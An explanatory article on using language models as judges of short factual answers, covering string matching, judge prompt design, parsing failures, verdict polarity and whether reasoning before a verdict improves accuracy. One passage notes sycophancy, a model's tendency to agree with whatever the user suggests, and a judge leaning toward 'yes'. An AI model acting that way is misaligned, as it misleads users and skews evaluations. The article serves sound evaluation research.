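# Language models as judges of short factual answers: prompts that ask for reasoning and then a verdict, and how they fail

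## What does a judge of short answers decide, and why is comparing strings not enough?

Developers measure what a language model knows by asking it short factual questions, such as who won a prize, what year an album came out, or what the largest city in a state is. A test may contain several thousand questions, each with a reference answer that the test's authors recorded as correct. The model under test writes a candidate answer to each question. People are good at deciding whether these answers are correct, but they are slow, so for years researchers used simple programs that compared the text of the candidate and reference answers. For most such tests, researchers now use a second language model as the judge, a practice called "LLM-as-a-judge". The judge reads the question and the candidate answer, usually along with the reference answer, and returns a verdict, most often yes or no. The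 tested model's score is the share of yes verdicts.

EVOUNA, a collection of model answers to public question sets, includes the question "What is the largest city in Ohio?", with reference answers such as "Cleveland, Ohio". Columbus has since overtaken Cleveland, and one system answered Columbus. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had annotators look up the facts for themselves, and the annotators marked Columbus correct. A text comparison and a 2026 language model given only the reference list both rejected it.

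### Three meanings of "yes"

A yes can mean that the candidate answer matches the reference answer, in whatever words. It can mean that the candidate answer is true. Or it can mean only that the candidate answer fits the question, as any person's name fits a "who" question and any city in Ohio fits this one. For most questions a right answer passes on all three counts, which makes the difference easy to overlook. When the reference answer is Cleveland, they come apart:

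| Candidate answer | Matches the reference? | True? | Fits the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland | yes | no | yes |
| Columbus | no | yes | yes |
| Toledo | no | no | yes |
| A city in the Midwest | no | yes | no |

A prompt for a judge therefore has to state whether "yes" means that an answer matches the reference or that it is correct. *Return or Revise?* (2026), a study of when a model should revise a draft answer, uses both kinds of prompt. One supplies a list of accepted answers and tells the judge to decide whether the candidate is "semantically equivalent to one accepted answer". The other supplies no reference answer and asks whether the proposed answer is correct. If the accepted answer is Cleveland, a judge under the equivalence prompt should reject Columbus, while a judge under the correctness prompt should accept it if the judge has accurate information about Ohio. Even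 when the instructions are clear, judges may not follow them. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judges often depart from a reference answer that conflicts with what they learned in training.

Deciding whether two answers match requires rules, mostly about the level of detail. *PEDANTS* (2024), which draws on the rules of quiz competitions, rejects "Europe" as the location of the Eiffel Tower if the reference answer is France, but accepts it if the intended answer was Europe. The equivalence prompt in *Return or Revise?* gives no credit for broader or narrower answers. Feng and colleagues accept a more precise answer if it is consistent with the reference answer. If the reference answer gives only the year, a full date passes under their rule but may fail under the *Return or Revise?* prompt.

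### Exact match and "contains" matching

Older tests avoided such decisions by comparing text. Exact match accepts a candidate answer only if its text equals a reference answer. In practice, the program first puts both strings in lower case and drops punctuation and articles. If a question has several reference answers, one match is enough. *What's in a Name?* (2021) writes this as EM(s, A) = max EM(s, a), where EM(s, a) is 1 if the candidate answer s matches the reference answer a and 0 otherwise, and the maximum runs over every a in the set of reference answers A. Six of the ten short-answer question sets from 2013 to 2019 listed in *Towards Robust Evaluation* (Srivastava and Memon, 2024) use exact match. "Contains" matching is looser and accepts a candidate answer if a reference answer appears anywhere inside it.

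Both rules fail when the model answers with an alias. If the reference answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation", an example from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), and the model writes "the FBI", neither rule finds a match. One remedy is to add aliases to the list of reference answers. *What's in a Name?* did this automatically with Freebase, a large database of facts that lists Joe Robbie Stadium, Pro Player Park and Land Shark Stadium as other names for Sun Life Stadium. This works for well-known entities, but *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) points out that it does little for numbers and common phrases, which such databases seldom contain.

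If the reference answer is "Cleveland", exact match rejects the full sentence "The largest city in Ohio is Cleveland", while "contains" matching accepts it. But "contains" matching also accepts "Cleveland was the largest until Columbus overtook it", which means Columbus. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, give a similar case in which a model asked who wrote *The Great Gatsby* mentions F. Scott Fitzgerald only as a friend of Hemingway's. "Contains" matching can also reject a correct answer because of its format. If the reference is "8 September 2010", it rejects a sentence that gives the date as September 8, 2010.

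Lists are also hard to grade. If a question asks for the two largest cities in Ohio and the reference answer is "Columbus and Cleveland", both rules give no credit to "Columbus", which is half right, or to "Cleveland and Columbus", which is complete. If the two cities are stored as separate reference answers, both rules accept "Columbus" alone as a complete answer. A model judge can handle the word order, but someone still has to decide how to grade a partial list. The guidelines of Wang and colleagues count one name as wrong when the question asks for four. The prompt for multi-answer questions in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) marks an answer incorrect if any item is outside the correct set, so an incomplete list of correct items can pass. *ListQA* (2026) has its judge mark each item separately, then computes a score from the share of listed items that are correct and the share of correct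 items that the model listed.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A false acceptance is a yes to a wrong answer, and a false rejection is a no to a right one. Suppose people have checked 100 candidate answers and found 70 right and 30 wrong, and a judge then gives these verdicts:

| | Judge says yes | Judge says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 63 | 7 (false rejections) | 70 |
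| Wrong answers | 6 (false acceptances) | 24 | 30 |

The false rejection rate is the share of right answers that the judge rejects, here 7 of 70, or 10%. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 6 of 30, or 20%. The overall error rate, 13 of 100, doesn't show that the judge is twice as likely to misjudge a wrong answer as a right one.

"Right" in such a table means right by the test's standard. A judge that rejects "Columbus" makes a false rejection if the standard is truth, but gives a correct verdict if the standard is a match with the reference answer, "Cleveland".

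String-matching rules err mostly by rejecting right answers. In a pilot study, Feng and colleagues told two models to answer concisely, which should suit exact match, and had people label the answers. Exact match accepted none of the 26 wrong answers but rejected 48 of the 115 right ones, a false rejection rate of 42%. "Contains" matching cut the false rejections to 19 but accepted 2 wrong answers.

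### Two manual re-evaluations from 2023

The flaws of exact match became hard to ignore once chatbots began answering in sentences. Researchers already knew it was too strict. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022), raters judged 55% of the answer pairs that did not match exactly to be equivalent. In 2023, two groups regraded model answers by hand and tested early model judges against those grades.

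Kamalloo and colleagues drew 301 questions at random from NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries with short answers, and collected answers from 12 systems, which gave 1,490 distinct question-and-answer pairs. Two of the researchers labeled every pair. They saw the question and the answer but not which system had produced it, and they could search the web for evidence. A third annotator settled the 202 pairs on which they disagreed. Nobody compared the answers with the reference list, so the labels are judgments of whether each answer is correct.

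Accuracy was on average 24 percentage points higher than under exact match. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that tended to reply in long statements, rose from 12.6% to 71.4%. With 64 worked examples in its prompt, it rose from 33.9% to 75.8% and overtook EMDR², which had ranked first under exact match. Exact match had therefore understated the systems' accuracy and ranked them in the wrong order.

The annotators accepted 493 pairs that exact match rejected. In 50.3% of these, the candidate answer meant the same as a reference answer but used different words. Another 20.6% came from questions with many possible answers and an incomplete reference list, and 15.0% came from differences in detail, such as "1960" versus "July 4, 1960". About 14% came from ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers.

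The same study tried InstructGPT and GPT-4 as judges. The prompt gave the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, and ended with "Is candidate correct?". Its example pairs the candidate Jicheng, a former name of Beijing, with the reference answer Peking, so it is unclear whether the judge should compare the two names or check the fact. The 493 false rejections fell to 149 with InstructGPT as judge and to 137 with GPT-4. But the judges also made a new kind of error, which was to accept answers containing unsupported claims. Annotators had rejected 86 of the answers that InstructGPT gave without examples in its prompt, and 47 of those contained claims that the annotators could not trace to any source. The InstructGPT judge accepted 30 of these 47, and GPT-4 accepted 9. As a result, the InstructGPT judge scored this version of the model nine points higher than the version with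 examples, while people scored it four points lower. The paper's abstract concludes that nothing could yet replace human evaluation, but its closing section calls a prompted judge a reasonable substitute except where long answers contain unsupported claims.

Wang and colleagues built a larger collection, EVOUNA, and graded it by a different standard. It holds answers from five systems (a retrieval system called FiD, GPT-3.5, two versions of ChatGPT, and Bing Chat) to 3,020 questions from Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open, and 1,938 from TriviaQA. They removed questions whose answers change over time and reference answers that were garbled, but they kept false reference answers and graded against them. Their human labels therefore record whether an answer matches the reference rather than whether it is true, so Cleveland could still count as the right answer for Ohio.

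One evaluation used exact match for FiD's short answers and, for the chatbots, checked whether the answer contained the reference string. Human graders still gave scores 10 to 17 points higher on Natural Questions and 7 to 8 points higher on TriviaQA. On Natural Questions, GPT-4 scored 61.8% by string matching and 78.8% by human grading. Most of the string-matching errors came from paraphrases, synonyms and answers that gave only part of the reference string, such as "Leonardo" for Leonardo da Vinci.

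The model judge in this study, GPT-3.5, did no better overall than string matching. From the proportions that Wang and colleagues give for Natural Questions, string matching had a false acceptance rate of about 4% and a false rejection rate of about 20%, compared with about 12% and 20% for GPT-3.5. The judge was more accurate than string matching on FiD's answers, which averaged five tokens (word fragments), but much less accurate on Bing Chat's, which averaged fifty. The judge's accuracy fell from 90% on the shortest answers to 40% on those above 175 tokens. Some errors had no visible cause, such as accepting Bidhan Chandra Roy as the first chief minister of West Bengal when the reference answer was Prafulla Chandra Ghosh. Wang and colleagues considered people still the most reliable graders and saw the model judge as a complement to string matching.

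### Model judges as the usual graders

Those verdicts concern models from 2022 and early 2023, and researchers have since moved toward using models as judges. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that judgments by an open model, Qwen 2.5 72B, had a correlation of 0.85 with human labels, compared with 0.22 for exact match. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* now describes the model judge as a standard tool. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a 1,000-question test of factual recall, includes a model judge. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) still uses pattern matching for multiple-choice items, but grades short answers by a majority vote of three model judges from different companies.

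The change of grader does not repair the reference answers. During its development, *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* turned up valid synonyms missing from its own lists, because many models kept giving them. Feng and colleagues measured the effect on a fresh sample from EVOUNA, with new human labels that record truth. The judge was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which saw the reference answers and no other evidence:

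| Grader | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0% | 82.1% |
| "Contains" matching | 5.8% | 28.4% |
| Model judge, yes or no | 2.7% | 19.8% |

The judge beats "contains" matching on both counts, yet it still rejects a fifth of the true answers. Much of that comes from scoring it against the truth instead of EVOUNA's labels. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the sampled answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect are true, and about 4% of those it marks correct are not. A judge that rejects an answer because Columbus and Cleveland don't match adds to the false rejections in this table, though it would have made no error by EVOUNA's labels.

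### The label "not attempted"

A judge that can only say yes or no has no good label for "I don't know". *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of 4,326 questions whose judge chooses among three labels. An answer is correct if it fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge. It is not attempted if it neither gives the reference answer in full nor contradicts it. If the question is which Dutch player scored against Argentina and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst, "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" counts as incorrect, and advice to look it up online counts as not attempted.

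The extra label distinguishes questions a model declined to answer from those it got wrong. In the 2024 results, GPT-4o answered 38% of all questions correctly and left only 1% unattempted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 29% right and declined 35%, but a larger share of its attempts were correct. A plain percentage of correct answers would show only that GPT-4o was ahead, and would reward a model for guessing. With three labels, a test can penalize wrong answers by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for no attempt and minus p for an error. If p is 9, answering raises a model's score only when more than 90% of its attempts are right.

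Tests draw the line between "incorrect" and "not attempted" in different places. SimpleQA's definitions count an incomplete answer with nothing false in it as not attempted. The prompt in *Cortex* (2026) counts incomplete answers as incorrect and keeps "not attempted" for refusals, admissions of ignorance and answers too vague to make a claim. Judges also mislabel answers. The judge in *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean counterpart of SimpleQA, labeled wrong answers "not attempted" until the prompt was rewritten.

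## How does a prompt that asks for reasoning and then a verdict work?

BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam use the same judge prompt. BrowseComp is OpenAI's 2025 test of web-browsing agents, and Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) prints the prompt in full, as does *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a Chinese counterpart to BrowseComp. The prompt contains the question, the tested model's whole reply and the reference answer. The judge fills in four fields in a fixed order: `extracted_final_answer`, `reasoning`, `correct` and `confidence`.

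### The four fields

Both tests ask the tested model for an explanation, a final answer and a confidence score, so a reply may mention several names or dates. The judge copies the model's final answer into `extracted_final_answer`, or writes "None" if the reply has no exact, final answer. If a reply considers both Cleveland and Columbus and ends with Columbus, the judge should compare only Columbus with the reference answer.

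By then the judge has already seen the reference answer, because a language model reads the whole prompt before it writes anything. So it could pick out whichever city agrees with the reference. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses two separate prompts instead. The first extracts the final answer from the reply, and only the second includes the reference answer and compares the two.

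In `reasoning`, the judge explains whether the extracted answer agrees with the reference answer, looking only for "meaningful differences". The instructions forbid it to comment on the background, to "attempt to solve the problem", or to argue for any answer other than the reference. One reason for these bans is that a judge that worked out its own answer would usually get it wrong, and might then reject a right one. OpenAI's o3-mini, the judge for Humanity's Last Exam, answered only 13.4% of the test's text-only questions correctly, and GPT-4o, the judge for BrowseComp-ZH, answered 6.2% of that test's questions correctly. Comparing two short answers is much easier than solving the problem. The bans also mean that "yes" indicates only that the extracted answer matches the reference answer, whether or not the reference is true.

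The comparison can still take some work. In a sample output from Phan and colleagues, the reference answer is cos(π/n) / (2(1 + cos(π/n))) and the candidate answer is cot(π/n) / (2 cot(π/2n)). The judge rewrites the cotangents with a half-angle identity, cancels sin(π/n), and finds that the two expressions are equal, without trying to solve the original problem.

The `correct` field holds the verdict, and it alone determines the accuracy score. The judge writes "yes" if the answers match or, for numerical problems, if they are within "a small margin of error", which the prompt does not define. It writes "no" if it finds any inconsistency or ambiguity. Scale AI says on its *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard page (2025) that different judges and prompts may disagree on edge cases such as acceptable precision, and encourages testers to document the judge and prompt they use.

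The last field, `confidence`, is easy to misread. It holds the tested model's confidence, not the judge's. The judge copies the percentage from the reply, or writes 100 if the reply gives none. Testers use these numbers to measure calibration, meaning whether a model that claims 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. Zhou and colleagues sort the answers into five bins by confidence and compute

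ECE = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |acc(i) − conf(i)|

where nᵢ is the number of answers in bin i, N is the total number of answers, acc(i) is the share of the bin's answers that are right, and conf(i) is their average confidence. Because of the default of 100, a wrong answer with no stated confidence counts as a wrong answer given with complete certainty.

### Why the order matters

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and on the tokens already written. Text that comes before the verdict can therefore influence it, and text that comes after cannot. If x is the prompt, r the reasoning and v the verdict, the probability of a given output is

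- reasoning first: p(r | x) × p(v | x, r)
- verdict first: p(v | x) × p(r | x, v)

In the first line, the verdict depends on the reasoning. In the second, the judge gives its verdict before its explanation, so the explanation cannot improve the verdict, though it may help a person who checks the judge's work. A verdict-only prompt asks for no explanation. In the BrowseComp prompt, the extracted answer can affect the reasoning, and both can affect the verdict. The confidence score comes after all three, so it cannot affect them.

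Reasoning written before the verdict can also make the verdict worse. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the three kinds of prompt on a different task, checking long medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria. It suggests that an inaccurate critique can lead a weaker judge to a wrong verdict. In seven of eight settings, explanations agreed with verdicts more often when the verdict came first. This fits the second formula, since a judge that has already written "yes" can write an explanation to match. Verdict-only prompts gave the most repeatable verdicts over five identical runs. However, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges choosing between pairs of answers became less consistent without an explanation.

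The distinction is less clear for thinking models, because they reason before they begin the visible output. For example, o3-mini may reach its decision before it fills in the first field, and its `reasoning` field may only restate that decision. A verdict-only prompt also does not stop a thinking model from reasoning.

### One answer from question to score

Suppose a test asks "In what year did the Golden Gate Bridge open?" and the reference answer is 1937. The tested model explains that work began in 1933 and took about four years, gives "May 27, 1937" as its final answer, and states a confidence of 90%. The judge's full output might be:

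```
{
  "extracted_final_answer": "May 27, 1937",
  "reasoning": "The reference answer is 1937. The extracted answer is a
                date in 1937. The question asks only for the year, so the
                added day and month are not a meaningful difference.",
  "correct": "yes",
  "confidence": 90
}
```

A program reads the `correct` field, converts "yes" to 1, and adds it to the model's total. It ignores the reasoning. If 1,500 of 2,500 answers get a yes, the model scores 60%. The program also puts this answer in the top confidence bin. If that bin holds 100 answers with an average confidence of 90%, and 70 of them are right, the bin's calibration gap is 20 percentage points.

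### Four ways the process breaks

The first step, extraction, can pick the wrong part of a long reply. If the model writes that the bridge "went up between 1933 and 1937 and opened in the second of those years", and the extracted answer is 1933, the judge will correctly find that 1933 does not match 1937 and will therefore reject a correct reply.

Some tests extract the answer before judging with regular expressions, which are fixed text patterns. These patterns often find nothing, and how often they fail varies by model. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports failure rates on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro of 1.3% for Gemma 3 27B and 47.4% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Zhou and colleagues used regular expressions for ordinary models, which mostly kept to the requested format. They had people extract the answers from AI search products, which followed instructions less reliably.

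Another failure occurs when the judge reaches its length limit before it writes a verdict. This is more likely when the prompt asks for reasoning first, because the verdict comes late in the output, but it can also happen when outputs are short. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) had seven judges give scores from 1 to 10 without asking them to reason first. For every judge, more than half of the unreadable outputs either ended before the score or gave it in words instead of a number.

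The parser, the program that reads the judge's output, can also pick up the wrong word. Suppose the candidate answer is 1933, and the judge writes "Yes, 1933 is a date in the bridge's history, but it is when construction began", then gives the verdict "no". A parser that takes the first "yes" or "no" will record a yes. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) therefore takes the last label in the output. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judge models, tries six kinds of pattern in turn, starting with a label in a box and ending with any use of "correct" or "incorrect" in the text. When several words match at the same step, it uses the last one. The final step must also check that "correct" is not part of "incorrect".

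Choosing between the first and last match can change a score. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) examines the programs that score multiple-choice tests for models that read images. These programs parse the tested model's reply rather than a judge's, but the same problem arises. Of the thirteen scripts released with one test, eleven keep the last matching letter and two keep the first. For one thinking model, that choice moved the score by 9.5 percentage points.

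The verdict can contradict the reasoning. A judge may write that both answers refer to 1937 and then answer "no". *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) looks for both a "no" after a favorable explanation and a "yes" after an unfavorable one. It uses GPT-4o to check whether each verdict agrees with its explanation, but not whether the code under review is correct. Ordinary scoring programs count the verdict without checking it against the explanation. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judge models, explicitly states that an explanation never overrides a verdict. Its parser never infers a missing verdict from the text, and conflicting verdicts make the output invalid.

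### Structured output and unreadable replies

Structured output prevents many parsing errors. At each step, the software lets the judge choose only tokens that fit a set format, such as a JSON object (a standard layout of named fields) in which `correct` can hold only "yes" or "no". The program then reads the verdict from that field instead of searching the reasoning for it. Phan and colleagues used this method with o3-mini. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, adopted it after a pilot in which Gemini 2.5 Pro compared pairs of answers and the parser could not read about 24% of its free-text verdicts.

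Simply asking for JSON in the prompt is less reliable. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that models with at least 1.5 billion parameters generally included the requested object, but only a few consistently returned it alone. One leading model left out closing brackets, so the study's parser had to tolerate small formatting errors.

With structured output, a judge can still extract the wrong date or contradict its own reasoning, and its output is still incomplete if it hits the length limit. If the format puts `correct` before `reasoning`, the judge gives its verdict first, even if the rest of the prompt asks for reasoning first.

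Testers therefore still need a rule for replies that the parser cannot read. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025), a test of models that use search engines and other tools, gives a tested model up to three retries if its output has no readable final answer. *Behind Aggregate Scores* never fills in a missing verdict, and one invalid output removes that question from every comparison involving the same judge setup. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) counts an unreadable reply as a failure if a simple search for the allowed labels also finds nothing. Hasan and Lwowski found three programs that guess instead, one by defaulting to "yes" and two by picking an option at random.

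Suppose a judge's outputs for 100 answers include 60 readable yeses, 30 readable noes and 10 that the parser cannot read. The tested model's score depends on the rule:

| Rule for the 10 unreadable outputs | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 60 of 100, or 60% |
| Leave them out | 60 of 90, or 66.7% |
| Count them as "yes" | 70 of 100, or 70% |

Real differences can be larger. In one test that Hasan and Lwowski studied, models look at pictures of industrial parts and say whether each part has a defect. The official scoring program matches an unreadable reply to the option with the most similar spelling. When a model replied "The object is a nail", the program matched this to "Yes" and marked it correct. Pixtral-12B scored 65.6% under this rule, but 44.4% when Hasan and Lwowski counted unreadable replies as wrong. The choice of rule made no difference for three other models, which gave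 clean option letters.

Counting unreadable replies as wrong also causes scoring errors. People read 110 of the replies in which the models had not given a clean letter, and found that 17% stated the right answer in words. A rule that accepts only letters would mark those replies wrong. The spelling rule marked 72% of the 110 correct, although the models had chosen any option in only 23%. Hasan and Lwowski recommend that testers report how many replies break the format and give the score under at least two rules.

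### When "yes" means a mistake

In the BrowseComp prompt, "yes" means the answer is right. Other prompts ask whether an answer contains a mistake, so "yes" means it is wrong. This choice is the prompt's polarity, and the scoring program has to match it. If someone switches to a prompt of the opposite polarity without changing the program, a model that got 70% of its answers right will appear to have scored 30%.

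In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied whether models recognize facts better than they recall them. They showed a model a question and a candidate answer, asked it to reason, and then asked for "True" or "False". One version of the prompt asked whether the answer was correct, and the other asked whether it was incorrect. They used both versions to reduce the effect of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user suggests.

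The same method can expose a judge's lean toward "yes". If 70% of candidate answers are right, a judge that always says yes will agree with the human labels 70% of the time when the prompt asks only "Is it correct?". Asked both ways, it will be right once and wrong once about every answer, for a score of 50%. For the wrong candidate answer 1933, the possible replies are:

| "Is 1933 correct?" | "Is 1933 incorrect?" | What the pair suggests |
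|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The judge recognizes the mistake |
| Yes | Yes | The judge leans toward "yes" |
| No | No | The judge leans toward "no" |
| Yes | No | The judge consistently accepts a wrong answer |

Asking both ways cannot detect the error in the last row because the two replies agree. Finding it requires comparing the replies with the reference answer or a human label.

### Which models serve as judges

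Testers often choose a judge that is older or cheaper than the strongest models they test:

| Work | Judge | What the judge returns |
|---|---|---|
| Nath and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4 Turbo | Correct, correct with bad formatting, or incorrect |
| Phan and colleagues, 2025 | o3-mini | The four fields |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o | The four fields |
| Davidson and colleagues, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Extracted answer, whether it is valid, whether it is correct |

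The newest of these prompts has no reasoning field, and Davidson and colleagues set the judge to minimal reasoning effort when they graded answers about invented facts. Those answers were easy to grade because the facts were invented. The imaginary drug Hoibalbali, for example, has no aliases. A simple text search gave scores comparable to the judge's.

Phan and colleagues name the version of their judge, o3-mini-2025-01-31, so that other testers can use the same one. Even a fixed version may give different verdicts on the same input. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each on identical inputs, at the setting meant to remove randomness. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts on pairs of answers changed from run to run, depending on the judge and the test.

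## Does reasoning before the verdict make the judge more accurate?

For short factual answers, reasoning before the verdict probably has little effect on accuracy if the judge is a capable recent model and has a reference answer. Small or older judges often gain more. The evidence is indirect, because most of the recent experiments use pairs of long responses, mathematics problems or multiple-choice questions. The word "reasoning" also means different things in different studies.

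### Prompted reasoning, thinking models and voting

Prompts that ask for reasoning and then a verdict, such as the BrowseComp one, use chain-of-thought prompting, which any language model can attempt. A thinking model is trained to reason, mostly on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and seldom on judging. Some models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3 family, let the user turn thinking on or off.

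A third method, self-consistency, runs the same judge several times on the same answer and takes the majority verdict. *Towards Robust QA Evaluation via Open LLMs* (Kamalloo, Upadhyay and Lin, 2024) illustrates it with the question of who lived in Jamestown before the English arrived. The reference answer is "Uninhabited" and the candidate answer is "Virginia Algonquians". Two of the three outputs contain the reasoning that the Algonquians lived in the area, and give the verdict yes. The third gives the verdict no because the candidate conflicts with the reference answer. The majority verdict is therefore yes. The prompt allows the judge to use its own knowledge as well as the reference answer. If the judge had to decide only whether the two answers match, the same vote would produce a false acceptance.

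### Arguments for and against

Written reasoning lets the judge extract the final answer before comparing it with the reference answer, while a verdict-only judge has to do both before it writes its first word. This should help most when the reply is long or the comparison takes some calculation. It should help less when the reply is just a year, because the judge doesn't need to extract the answer.

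The explanation also leaves a record that people can check. If a judge rejects Columbus as the largest city in Ohio, an explanation, unlike a bare "no", usually shows whether the judge misread the reply or compared it with an outdated reference answer.

On the other hand, a judge that reasons before its verdict may start solving the question itself, or may bring in points unrelated to correctness. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of both. Two responses answered a multiple-choice question about testing a patient's sense of vibration, and the judge had to pick the better one without a reference answer. It picked the right response with thinking off. With thinking on, it decided that the answer should be a different option, criticized the right response for not fully explaining why a 128 Hz tuning fork is better than a 256 Hz one, and picked the wrong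 response.

Reasoning can also magnify the effect of a badly chosen instruction. *SLMJury* told small judges to be strict. This instruction lowered the accuracy of Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model, by 1.4 percentage points when the model gave one-word verdicts, but by 11.9 points when it reasoned first, because its reasoning raised doubts about correct answers.

### Tests with a reference answer

Kamalloo and colleagues ran the most direct test on ordinary short-answer questions in a 2024 study. They reused the 301 questions, 12 systems and human labels from the 2023 manual re-evaluation of NQ-Open. Their main judge was Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For each version of the method, they ranked the 12 systems by the judge's scores and measured the correlation between that ranking and the human one. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

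| Version | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|
| No reasoning, one output | 0.816 |
| No reasoning, vote of three | 0.865 |
| Reasoning and few-shot examples, one output | 0.874 |
| Reasoning and few-shot examples, vote of three | 0.930 |
| Reasoning and few-shot examples, vote of nine | 0.938 |

Reasoning and voting each appear to help, and combining them works best. But the prompts that asked for reasoning also contained few-shot examples, and the others did not, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain came from reasoning. The study also measured how well the judge ranked systems, not how accurate its individual verdicts were. A judge that wrongly rejected a tenth of every system's correct answers could still rank the systems well.

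Stronger judges had less room to improve. GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.958 without examples and 0.970 with them, both without voting. How the outputs were generated also mattered. Zephyr's three votes came from beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations. When the researchers instead generated three outputs by sampling at random from the likelier tokens, the correlation fell from 0.930 to 0.898.

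*SLMJury* provides newer evidence, though not on factual recall. The judges were 16 open models with at most 14 billion parameters. They received a question, a reference and a tested model's worked solution. The questions came from eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning. In one condition the judge had 10 tokens for a one-word verdict, and in the other it had up to 8,192 tokens to reason first.

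Of the 13 models that ran both ways, seven were more accurate with reasoning and six without. The smallest tended to gain the most. Llama 3.2 1B rose from 43.2% to 65.5%, while the two 14-billion-parameter models in this comparison lost 1.6 and 2.4 points. The Phi-4 family allows a comparison of prompted and trained reasoning:

| Judge | Reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | none | 89.6% |
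| Phi-4 | requested by the prompt | 87.2% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | built in by training | 88.2% |

The effect of reasoning also depended on the type of question. One-word verdicts were more accurate for eight of the 13 judges on mathematics, while reasoning was more accurate for eight on general reasoning tests. The largest gap was on WinoGrande, a test that asks which noun a pronoun refers to, where Qwen3-4B scored 71.4% with a one-word verdict and 94.6% with thinking on. Checking a name or date against a reference answer is probably closer to checking the final number in a mathematics solution, where reasoning added little. However, the one-word prompt also included an instruction to look only at the final answer, which may explain part of its advantage.

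### Turning thinking on and off

Zhang and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3 as judges, with thinking on and off. The models chose the better of two responses in the JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2 datasets, and the researchers compared each choice with the recorded preference. Both prompts asked for an explanation before the verdict, so the experiment measures the effect of thinking, not of writing an explanation.

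Thinking raised average accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the model with 4 billion, and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the model with 8 billion. The gains were clearest in mathematics and coding. On knowledge and safety questions they were small, and thinking sometimes made the judge worse.

Zhang and colleagues report that the two modes usually agreed on factual recall and concise questions, but they base this on reading individual cases and give no rate of agreement. In one case, two responses explained why Mars looks red, one naming iron oxide and the other copper oxide, and the judge caught the mistake in both modes. Such agreement would be expected if simple facts can be judged without reasoning. However, the judges compared pairs of responses without a reference answer, and two modes of one model can also agree because both rely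 on the same factual error.

### Removing the explanation

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tested the opposite change. Thirteen judges compared responses first with a prompt that asked for an explanation, and then with one that asked only for the verdict. The judges were again comparing general responses, some of them long, rather than short factual answers. Each of the 650 questions had six responses. In the easy set, these came from models of clearly different ability, and in the hard set, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

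Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The researchers counted a pair as inconsistent if the judge's preference did not stay with the same response when the two changed places. The table gives the share of inconsistent pairs for six of the judges:

| Judge | Easy, with explanation | Easy, verdict only | Hard, with explanation | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |
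| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 13.3% | 19.1% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 15.2% | 43.6% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |

Without the explanation, 10 of the 13 judges became less consistent on the easy set. On the hard set, seven became less consistent and six more consistent. The largest losses were among weaker models, while DeepSeek V3 did better without an explanation on both sets. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a thinking model, could still reason under the verdict-only prompt.

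Of these, the easy set's factuality questions are the most like short factual tests, and the effect was weaker on them. Seven judges became less consistent, five became more consistent and one did not change. Llama 3.1 8B again got worse by the most, with its inconsistency rising from 20.4% to 36.0%.

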